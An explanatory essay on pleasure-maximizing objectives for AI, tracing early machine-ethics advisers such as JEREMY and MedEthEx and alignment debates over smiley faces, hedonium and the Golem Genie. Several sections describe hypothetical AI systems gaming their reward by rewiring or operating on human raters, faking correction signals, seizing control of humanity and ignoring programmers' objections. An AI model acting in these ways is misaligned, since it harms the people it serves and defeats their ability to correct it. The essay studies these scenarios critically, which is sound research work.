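# Pleasure as an objective for AI: does the danger lie in hedonism or in strong optimization?

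## Why did one objective look harmless in one machine and disastrous in another?

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should do whatever brings the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure, counting everyone affected equally. Because it turns a moral choice into a sum, it was an obvious theory to try on a computer. In the mid-2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen built a program based on it called JEREMY, which they describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). JEREMY adds up the pleasure scores that a user has entered for several possible actions and displays the action with the highest total, and the user then decides what to do.

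In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined giving the same theory to a machine that could rearrange all the matter within its reach. They wrote that it might fill its part of the universe with tiny digital minds, each looping a single blissful experience.

Neither group thought hedonistic utilitarianism was good enough. Anderson and her colleagues moved on from it because it can permit violating one person's rights for a large enough gain to others, an old objection to the theory that has nothing to do with computers. Muehlhauser and Helm expected it to make human beings lose nearly everything they value. The two machines differ in several ways, and it is not obvious which difference makes the objective disastrous in one of them.

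### Pleasure as the measure of right action

Hedonism can mean either of two claims. Psychological hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain motivate people. Ethical hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, after whom the Andersons' program is named, asserted both in the first two sentences of his main work on morals. Only the ethical claim bears on what objective to give a machine, since a programmer can tell a machine to produce pleasure regardless of what motivates people. An ethical hedonist can still value friendship, knowledge and freedom, but only as means to pleasure.

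Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a feeling, or a felt quality that all pleasant experiences share. Others think it is an attitude, such as being pleased that one's daughter has passed an exam. A philosopher can defend hedonism without settling the question, but a programmer has to pick something for the machine to count.

Bentham thought that pleasures and pains differ in size. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that the size of each depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, how likely it is to be followed by more of the same kind, how likely it is not to be followed by the opposite kind, and how many people it affects. To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures it would bring each affected person, subtracts the pains, and combines the results for everyone. Bentham wanted legislators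 to keep this procedure in mind and follow it as closely as they could, though he did not expect anyone to complete it before every moral judgment.

The theory that the Andersons and Armen programmed, hedonistic act utilitarianism, makes this balance the test of right action. In symbols, let *a* be an action and let *i* stand for each person it affects. If *p* is the pleasure and *d* the displeasure that the action would probably bring that person, its net pleasure is

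V(*a*) = Σᵢ [*p*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ(*a*)]

and the right action is the one with the largest V among the set A of actions open to the agent. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house. Helping would give the friend 5 units of pleasure and cost you 2, for a total of 3. Staying at home would give you 3 and cost the friend 1, for a total of 2, so you should help. If the evening at home were worth 5 to you, its total would rise to 4 and you should stay in. The promise has no weight of its own. It counts only through its effects on how people feel.

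The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism down into eleven claims. Classic utilitarianism holds, among other things, that only consequences determine whether an act is right, that only pleasure and pain matter in the consequences, that an act must have the best consequences and not merely satisfactory ones, that the total matters and not the average, and that everyone's benefit counts equally. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so one can value only pleasure without requiring the best consequences, or require the best consequences while also valuing other things.

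That last choice divides monists from pluralists. Monists recognize one ultimate value, which utilitarians usually take to be happiness or something close to it. Pluralists recognize several that do not reduce to one another. G. E. Moore, for instance, counted beauty and knowledge alongside pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monism is simpler but may miss much of what ethical life is like, while pluralists have to explain how to compare values that differ in kind.

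### Objectives, advisers and agents

In computing, an objective is the standard used to score a machine's options or outcomes. A programmer may write it by hand, or training may instil it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which behavior collects the most reward over time. A hedonic objective scores outcomes by the pleasure they contain, or by some measurable sign of it. Like the theories behind them, objectives can be monistic, based on one kind of value, or pluralistic, based on several.

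Maximizing a number does not make a machine utilitarian in the moral sense. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, suggest that present-day AI is arguably utilitarian "by design", because training pushes a system towards the highest score on some function. That stretches the word a good deal, since a chess program also pursues the highest score, and its score doesn't measure anyone's happiness. Utilitarians have a view about what is worth maximizing, and an egoist could use the same machinery to maximize only their own welfare.

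The same objective can also be given to machines that do very different jobs. JEREMY is an adviser, a machine that ranks options a person has entered and leaves the choice and the action to that person. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the classical definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of a goal. The agents that worry alignment researchers also find their own options, plan over many steps and carry out the plan. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine is an agent of this kind.

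### Two fields with different questions

Machine ethics took shape in the early 2000s, with Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson among its founders. It aims to make machines behave acceptably towards people by giving them ethical principles. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons described first settling on an ethical theory, or at least a promising approach, and then making it precise enough to program. The field's central question has therefore been which moral theory to encode, and researchers have tried utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, lists of duties and virtue ethics. Machines that advise people were a starting point, but the ultimate goal, as Susan Leigh Anderson wrote in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), was a machine that acts ethically on its own. Even so, the founders deliberately kept to modest machines. Michael Anderson recalled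 in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021) that people regarded the idea as science fiction, so the group worked on immediate, practical problems in the hope of persuading them otherwise.

AI alignment grew out of a worry about how powerful machines could become. In 1951 Alan Turing said that machines might outstrip human abilities and take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built the modern field on such concerns in the 2000s and 2010s. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the name to around 2016. The term has since come to cover other aims, including getting chatbots to follow instructions and keeping AI from worsening social ills. In the older sense,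 which is the one relevant to a pleasure-maximizer, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers with this concern ask what a very capable system would do with any goal, and they use moral theories mainly as examples. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss paperclips in much the same way as pleasure.

The two fields overlap. Muehlhauser and Helm use "machine ethics" in their title, and Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that the fields fundamentally disagree, since a machine aligned with human values would count as a moral agent by the standards of machine ethics. Still, the difference in questions partly explains the difference in alarm. Someone choosing a theory for a small adviser will test it against moral intuitions about cases, while someone imagining an unstoppable agent will look for the most extreme world the theory would favor.

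### Four candidate sources of danger

This section is about one kind of bad outcome, in which human beings lose their lives or most of what they care about. The outcome has to be described in terms of human loss because a committed hedonist could see nothing wrong with a universe of blissful little minds.

The fault may lie in hedonism itself, as a theory of value. Bostrom described a case, retold in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true and a superintelligent machine acts on it. The machine then has strong moral reason to turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are inefficient by that standard, so everybody dies. The machine is doing what the correct ethics requires, so the deaths don't come from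 a mistake in translating ethics into an objective. But the machine is also a superintelligence that maximizes its objective, so the case cannot show how much of the harm comes from hedonism alone.

A machine needs a measurable stand-in for pleasure, called a proxy, because it cannot work with the word as people loosely understand it. The resulting objective may differ from the value the designer meant it to express. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) collects some stock examples. A machine told to make us smile paralyzes our facial muscles into permanent grins. One told to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. One told to make all people happy kills everyone, because that leaves no unhappy people.

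These examples fail in different ways. The grins involve no pleasure, so a hedonist would object to them as much as anyone. The killing exploits the wording "all people", and an objective that adds up pleasure would not reward it, because an empty world scores zero. The electrodes are harder to classify. If they produce intense and lasting pleasure, a hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a feeling may have to admit that the machine did as it was told, and the objection is then to the theory of value. Whether a disaster belongs under this heading can therefore depend on what one takes pleasure to be.

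The danger may come from maximizing one fixed quantity. Muehlhauser and Helm note that a machine built to maximize paperclips would not stop once it had made plenty and turn to something else, and the same holds for a machine built to maximize pleasure. If this is the source of the danger, maximizing some other goal could be just as dangerous. Recognizing more values would not obviously help, because a weighted sum of pleasure, knowledge and friendship still gives the machine a single number to maximize, with weights that somebody chose in advance.

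**The strength and independence of the machine.** Optimization strength is how far a system can push the world towards what its objective ranks highest, compared with what would have happened without it. Independence is how much it does without a person choosing, approving or carrying out its actions. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that machine ethicists had been assuming that the machine cannot redesign itself, that people remain more powerful than it is, that tests resemble real use, and that development goes step by step under human supervision. In their view, none of these assumptions need hold for machines with human-level abilities or more. On this account, the objective in JEREMY was never safe, and it looked harmless only because the machine could not act on it.

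Writers on the subject seldom separate the strength of the optimizer, the specification gap, and the theory of value. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that handing any existing moral theory to an all-powerful enforcer would cause harm, and they blame two of the enforcer's properties. "Superpower" is its unprecedented ability to reshape reality, and "literalness" is its tendency to follow exact specifications where a person would use common sense. These correspond roughly to strength and the specification gap. But a few pages later they make an argument about the theory of value, taking our dislike of a pleasure-filled universe as a sign that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

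The formula for net pleasure helps to separate these factors. The theory of value determines what goes into V. The specification gap is the difference between V and the function the machine actually computes. Maximizing is the instruction to take the action with the largest V, rather than one that is good enough. Strength and independence depend on how many actions the set A contains, how drastic they are, who draws up the list, and who acts on the result. A designer can change any one of these factors without changing the others.

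JEREMY and the imagined superoptimizer make a poor experiment by this standard. They share a theory of value, and both pick the largest total. But JEREMY relies on a user's rough estimates about particular people, while the superoptimizer needs a built-in definition of pleasure. They also differ enormously in A. The features they share may still contribute to the disaster, just as dry hay can feed a fire in one barn while an equally full barn never burns. Hedonism, or maximizing, could be harmless in a weak machine and ruinous in a strong one.

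More telling comparisons change one thing at a time. One keeps the powerful agent but gives it duties or people's preferences to serve instead of pleasure. Another keeps both the power and the pleasure but has the machine stop at a satisfactory level. A third keeps the objective but removes the machine's ability to act. The results matter to anyone who builds such systems, because each fault needs a very different remedy. If the problem is hedonism, we need better moral philosophy, and if it is the proxy, we need better measurement. If the problem is maximizing, the machine needs a different rule for choosing, and if it is the machine's strength, the people in charge need to limit what it can do without them.

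## How did the hedonistic calculators work, and why did they seem safe?

JEREMY is simple enough to work through by hand. Anderson and colleagues describe an input screen where the user types a description of an action and the name of one person it affects. The user rates that person's pleasure on a five-level scale, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and says whether this result is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for everyone else the action affects, and then for each alternative action.

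The program turns these choices into numbers. The five levels of pleasure count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. JEREMY multiplies each person's level by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose a user is choosing between two actions that affect Ann and Bob:

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
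|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | very pleasurable, somewhat likely: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | somewhat displeasurable, very likely: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Action B | somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | neither pleasurable nor displeasurable: 0 | 0.8 |

JEREMY recommends B because, although Ann might enjoy A more, her enjoyment is less certain and A would probably displease Bob. A small change in the user's guesses can change the recommendation. If the user thought Ann was very likely to enjoy A, her part of the total would rise to 1.6, the two actions would tie at 0.8, and JEREMY would display both.

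No person can add more than 1.6 to a total or subtract more than 1.6 from it, so one person's ecstasy cannot outweigh the interests of a crowd. But the same limit hides large differences, because "very displeasurable" has to cover both a wretched evening and torture. If torturing one person would very probably give three others a somewhat pleasant evening, the total is 3 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.8, and JEREMY ranks the torture above an action that leaves everyone unaffected. A follower of Bentham could fairly blame the scale rather than the theory. The limit also applies only to each person's share, so a total can keep growing as the user enters more names.

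JEREMY's user enters estimates for only three of Bentham's seven features of pleasure, which are intensity, likelihood and the number of people affected. How long a pleasure lasts and whether it later leads to more pleasure or to pain count only if the user considers them when choosing an intensity level. The program cannot check the user's estimates against how anyone actually feels.

Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version might follow the theory better than people do, because a programmer could make it do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and "consider all possible actions". JEREMY is far from considering all possible actions, since it compares only those the user types in. A program that searched for more options would follow the theory more closely, but it would also take over from the user in selecting which actions to compare, which matters a great deal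 once a machine can act on what it finds.

### Wrong answers in particular cases

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for an ethical theory. It should be consistent, cover every dilemma, be possible for people to follow, and give verdicts that agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could pass the first three, but that most ethicists believe it fails the last. Their example was that the theory can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

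Suppose a user tells JEREMY that death is very displeasurable, survival is very pleasurable, and every outcome is very likely. Each survival then adds 1.6 and each death subtracts 1.6. Killing one person to save five scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4, and letting the five die scores 1.6 − 5 × 1.6 = −6.4, so JEREMY would display the killing as the best action. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who thinks the killing is wrong has to reject either the theory or the way the user scored a death.

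*A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011), a later account of this work, also objects that the theory considers only future consequences, while what people deserve depends partly on what they have done. JEREMY has no field for recording that one person worked for a reward and another cheated.

Other writers on utilitarian machines had similar worries. Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, observed that Bentham's calculus appeals to engineers because it lets them calculate right and wrong. Grau's example of what can go wrong is a doctor who takes the organs of one healthy but lonely person to save five others.

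Grau also discusses a far more powerful machine, VIKI, the artificial intelligence in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. VIKI seizes control of humanity to stop it from destroying itself, and the film gives no reason to think that VIKI has miscalculated. Grau's main concern is still justice, because the machine may sacrifice a few people for the many. Grau suggests that we may already not want human beings to live by utilitarianism for the same reason. On this view, a utilitarian machine's power makes its injustices larger, but the problem is of the same kind.

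Grau did not think this ruled out utilitarian robots. The philosopher Bernard Williams had objected that utilitarianism asks people to set aside the attachments and projects that make their lives their own. In Williams's view, a man who saves his wife from danger should not first need an impartial justification for preferring her to a stranger. Grau replied that this objection has little force against a robot if its designer has given it no such attachments.

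Some writers accept the verdict that troubled the Andersons. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, imagines two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third car swerves towards the five. The two cars' computers coordinate so that the car with one occupant runs itself off the road, making room for the other to escape. Della Foresta counts this as the right result and a point in the theory's favor, because adding up consequences always gives a machine an answer, while several independent rules may conflict.

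### From a sum of pleasure to several duties

The Andersons and Armen drew the opposite lesson and turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, which are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favors, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. The duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, which explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

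Ross offered only intuition as a way to decide between conflicting duties. Anderson and colleagues feared that people would use this freedom to justify whatever they felt like doing, so they built a second adviser, MedEthEx, which learns a rule from cases that ethicists agree on. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx compares the two options by scoring each from −2 to 2 on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy.

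In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Trying again to persuade the patient scores 2 for preventing harm, 2 for improving the patient's life and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and 2. Trying again therefore has the higher total, 3 to −2. But the ethicists whose judgments the team used held that the correct answer is to accept the refusal, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

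Giving autonomy more weight does not fix the sum, because no set of positive weights gets both this case and another training case right. This case requires the weight on autonomy to be more than four thirds of the other two weights combined. In the other case, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer, and the correct answer is to try again. Trying again scores 1, 1 and −1, and accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and 1, so the weight on autonomy has to be less than the other two combined.

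Anderson and colleagues had already decided that simple weights could not capture how the duties relate, so MedEthEx learned a set of thresholds instead. From four training cases it produced a rule that also gave the right answer in the other 14 possible cases of this kind. The rule is to challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or badly set back the patient's quality of life. The move from JEREMY to MedEthEx therefore changed two things at once, because MedEthEx used more than one value and no longer picked the largest total. This does not establish whether either change would make a powerful machine safer.

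The medical dilemma may not favor Ross over the utilitarians. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, defend a form of hedonistic act utilitarianism whose goal is a good enough outcome instead of the best one. They argue that it leads to the same decision as the Andersons' duties in a case about when a robot should override an elderly patient's wishes.

### Why start with an adviser?

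Anderson and colleagues gave four practical reasons for building advisers before machines that act. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited set of circumstances, which makes the task manageable. The public would accept it more easily because people would still make the ethical decisions. It can ask its users for the information it needs, which is hard for AI in general to get. And because ethicists themselves disagree about some dilemmas, it can leave the difficult ones to its user. Susan Leigh Anderson added in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* that the designers of an adviser don't have to judge the moral status of the machine itself.

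These choices removed most of the ways JEREMY could do harm, because a person can ignore a bad recommendation. But none of the four reasons is that a machine acting on the theory might be catastrophic. The closest is disagreement among ethicists, which is also a worry about wrong answers in particular cases.

The Andersons did build a machine that acted, but they gave it few choices, and duties instead of a hedonic objective. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, describe how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. An overseer, typically a doctor, tells it when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much good taking it could do, and how quickly the harm would develop or the benefit disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates its three duties. It reminds the patient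 when its learned principle favors doing so, and emails the overseer if a missed dose could cause harm or the loss of considerable benefit. The Andersons added that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right.

JEREMY's developers did not dismiss the prospect of much more capable machines. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson remarked that if superintelligence arrives and we have given little thought to how we want such machines to treat us, we will probably have little say in the matter. JEREMY was not meant to solve that problem.

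### Utilibot, a household robot meant to act

The contents list for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) includes the Andersons' work, an early version of Grau's paper and a design for a utilitarian household robot. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposes this robot, which would do chores, watch over its owner's health and choose its own actions. The paper sketches how one might build it, in three versions.

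The first version would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter for a single owner. It would score outcomes by the owner's physical health, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 104°F might score −800. The owner would wear a monitor that sends readings such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and temperature to the robot. One part of the software would estimate the owner's risk of stroke or heart attack, and another would track household hazards such as wet floors and cleaning chemicals. A planner would use these estimates to work out the best available action in every situation the robot might encounter.

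In the second version, Cloos replaces physical health with Bentham's pleasure and pain. The owner would fill in a questionnaire about how healthy they feel, and the robot would suggest exercise, read books aloud and listen to the owner's troubles. The third version would aim at something closer to happiness and take a second person into account. So by 2005 Cloos had already proposed giving a hedonic objective to a machine that acts. The machine's power would have been modest, since the designer still supplied its tasks.

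Cloos took the risks of household robots seriously, and nearly all the risks Cloos described were accidents. Homes are unpredictable, and a robot's sensors miss things. Falls, poisoning and burns are the leading causes of fatal accidents in the home, and a robot that cooks and cleans could cause any of them. It might also fail to notice a medical emergency. Cloos even worried that a robot in an abusive household might learn to threaten people by imitating its members.

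An earlier robot, Care-O-bot, had relied on backup sensors and restrictions on its movements for safety. Cloos thought that such built-in precautions would not be enough for more independent robots, and that a utilitarian robot could work out for itself what was safe by giving low scores to outcomes that harmed people. Cloos called this approach "safety through morality".

This looks harder than it sounds. To keep the robot from spraying cleaning fluid on food, its designer has to foresee the hazard, give that situation a negative reward, and train the robot to connect it with poisoning. Cloos lists giving an aspirin among the harmless things the robot could do for a person having a stroke, but aspirin can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding rather than a clot. A robot with the right goal could therefore still injure its owner because its designer was wrong about medicine.

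### Too many consequences to calculate

A machine that really followed the theory might also have been impossible to build. Cloos discusses an objection from Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) that no computer can work out all the consequences of every action, for everyone affected, for all time. Cloos replies that most utilitarians use the greatest total to define which action is right, and do not expect anyone to calculate it before acting. A robot can decide in another way, such as by estimating the likely results of a few options. Della Foresta similarly suggests that a machine could concentrate on its immediate surroundings and give distant effects little weight.

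Roboticists have done this on a small scale. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes a robot that uses an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict the results of its own actions and those of others nearby.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) made the old objection more precise by using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The number of calculations JEREMY performs grows slowly. Four actions and ten people require 40 multiplications, and doubling the number of people only doubles that.

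The calculation becomes hard when the value of a choice depends on what else one chooses. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where two ingredients taste good separately and horrible together, so finding the best salad means considering combinations. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 different salads, and judging one every second would take about 34 years. A computer judging a billion combinations a second would still need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. Actions can interact in the same way, as when two medicines each help a patient but do harm together.

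Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work it requires grows in this explosive way. Stenseke finds further difficulties in working out what causes what, and in acting in a changing world that a machine can only partly observe, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". These problems aren't specific to utilitarianism, since Stenseke finds similar ones in theories based on duties and virtues. The practical lesson is to accept decisions that are good enough for the time and computing power available. Stenseke's later thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. The Andersons did something close to this when they confined MedEthEx to a single medical dilemma.

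This is not very reassuring, because the mathematics concerns the effort needed to guarantee the best answer in the hardest cases, and a machine can do a great deal without that guarantee. Chess programs cannot examine every possible game, yet they easily beat the best human players. A machine that maximized pleasure would also have to rely on estimates and shortcuts, but if those were good enough, it could still find plans that no human would have thought of or approved.

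## What did alignment researchers say a powerful pleasure-maximizer would do?

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), published a few years before JEREMY and the Utilibot, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines far more intelligent than people and giving them the goal of human happiness. He had little faith in fixed laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes, so he proposed shaping the machine's goals instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use what these machines had learned to reward a far more intelligent machine, so that it learned to do whatever makes people happy.

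Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and advised against reducing its values to a single number like that. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2005), submitted to the 2005 machine ethics symposium that included Cloos's Utilibot, added more protections. The machine would aim at long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, and would concentrate on the least happy people. It would count the dead as being as unhappy as possible, so that it could never gain by killing someone miserable. People can be satisfied with lives that contain little pleasure, so life satisfaction is not quite what a hedonist values, but the proposal is close enough to raise the same problems.

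By then, critics in online discussions were objecting that such a machine would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard thought this absurd because it assumed that people would be better than a superintelligence at recognizing humans and their expressions.

### The argument about smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this objection famous in a chapter on AI risk, circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it can make objects that set off its smile recognizer and take far fewer resources than happy people do.

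Yudkowsky compared this to a story about the US Army that Muehlhauser and Helm also tell. Researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest, and it did well until they tried it on new photographs. All the original photographs with tanks had come from a sunny day and all those without from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story may be a legend, and other versions reverse the weather, but a network can make this error whenever two features always appear together in training.

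Hibbard objected in a public email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), that his original proposal had never mentioned the kind of neural network the army used. His main complaint in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) is that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to take over a galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, said that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and correct, because "The AI *is* the code." In a further message, which Hibbard quoted and answered on 15 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any superintelligence, he wrote, could see that a molecular smiley differs from a smiling person. But if its training examples were smiling people, labeled positive, and dogs, cats and boats, labeled negative,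 those examples would not determine whether a molecular smiley belongs with the people or with the boats. The programmers have a firm opinion, but they still have to get it into the machine.

Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on such classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had already replaced the permanently wired recognizer in 2004 with one that kept learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky answered that this machine could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a speaker and a person, but that knowledge protects people only if the reward depends on it. The machine could also fake any new signal that people use to correct it.

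In an email of 7 June, Hibbard had asked for a fairer test, using a machine that recognizes people's emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning as people change. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and models what satisfies each person in the long run. It also uses something like an average of everyone's happiness, so it has no reason simply to increase the number of people. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

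A machine that maximizes average happiness can still gain by creating people who are easy to please. If ten people each have a happiness of 5, creating 90 more with a happiness of 10 raises the average from 5 to 9.5.

Hibbard later conceded part of the argument. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the 2001 design might lead a machine to alter human beings so that they expressed more happiness. One drawing in the book shows a machine operating on a person's brain so that the person will reward it whether or not it helps. Hibbard's remedy was to change whose judgment counts. Suppose *n* people are alive today and the machine is considering a possible future *w*. An obvious score is

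(1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ,later(*w*)

where *r*ᵢ,later is the rating that person *i* would give the future while living in it. The machine can raise this score by operating on the raters. Hibbard replaced it with

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ,now(*w*)

where *r*ᵢ,now is the rating that the person as they are today would give after exploring a simulation of that future. Most people today would presumably give a low rating to a future of compulsory brain surgery, however cheerful the patients. Creating new people doesn't help the machine either, because only people who already exist get a rating. Hibbard still wanted the machine to relearn these ratings periodically, so that it would not hold humanity to outdated values. But it no longer has a hedonic objective. It aims for futures that people would approve of, whether or not those futures contain the most pleasure.

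### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm extended the worry from one design to moral theories in general. They imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that sometimes does exactly what its owner orders, with results the owner did not want. They expect trouble because of the genie's superpower and literalness, described earlier.

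The genie stands for what Muehlhauser and Helm call a machine superoptimizer, meaning one that is simply very good at achieving its goals in many environments. They avoid the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty and modesty. How a superoptimizer would maximize pleasure depends on how its programmers define pleasure, and Muehlhauser and Helm work through several possibilities.

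The programmers might use human neuroscience. On the account Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that maximized this gloss in humans could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to make every sensation as pleasant as possible. It might be easier still to rebuild our brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt wonderful.

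A broader definition of pleasure would count anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its own reward signal to the highest number it can hold. Muehlhauser and Helm say elsewhere in the chapter that the brain's dopamine reward system produces desire, so by their account this definition may measure how much a creature wants something rather than how much it enjoys it.

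If the programmers manage to specify pleasurable experience itself, the machine might produce the blissful little minds described earlier. It would make them as small as possible to fit in more of them.

### Perverse instantiation and hedonium

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine satisfies its goal as stated but violates its programmers' intentions. Examples include paralyzing people's faces into grins and implanting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers. Forbidding one method may only lead the machine to another. If the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, for instance, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

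Hedonium, or matter arranged for maximum pleasure, need not be a perverse instantiation, because a programmer who wanted the most pleasure possible would get it. Bostrom pointed out that such a programmer would still be taking a huge risk. To make hedonium efficiently, the machine must remove everything pleasure does not require, such as memory, language or perhaps most of the brain. If its theory of consciousness is slightly wrong, it could fill the universe with computations that feel nothing, which even a convinced hedonist would consider worthless.

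These outcomes look similar from a distance, since in each one a machine covers everything with copies of something small. A hedonist would sort them by how much pleasure they contain:

| Outcome | Is there any pleasure in it? | Could a hedonist object? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley faces | No | Yes, the machine is maximizing the wrong thing |
| Reward counters that feel nothing | No | Yes, for the same reason |
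| People lying on the ground in bliss | Yes, if pleasure is a feeling | Mainly that the same resources could produce more pleasure |
| Hedonium that really feels pleasure | Yes, as much as possible | Not on grounds of value |

The answers depend partly on the kind of hedonism. Someone who thinks pleasure is an attitude could deny that a very simple mind has any. The machine would then have to build larger minds, but it could still mass-produce ones that were delighted about things that had never happened. A hedonist could also say that we have no duty to create new beings, however happy they would be. That would rule out filling the universe with them, but it would not protect existing people from having bliss imposed on them.

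The smiley faces depend on both of the genie's properties, its literalness and its power. A machine with common sense would not mistake them for happiness, and a weak one could not make many of them. Hedonism is not to blame in that case. With hedonium, literalness hardly matters, because a machine that understood a committed hedonist perfectly and wanted only to carry out that person's wishes would do the same thing. The outcome follows from the theory of value, the instruction to maximize, and the power to obey it.

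The genie also rules everywhere, and nobody can ever change its instructions, but Muehlhauser and Helm do not list these features among the causes of trouble. A genie that let its owner reconsider after a day would be much less frightening, even if it were just as powerful and literal during that day.

### Would a superintelligence be so literal?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would take its goal literally. The title refers to a machine that tries to maximize human pleasure by putting everyone on a drip. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its information may be out of date, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers protested that the drip was not what they meant, it would have excellent evidence that its reasoning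 had gone wrong. A machine that ignored them would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore thinks such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

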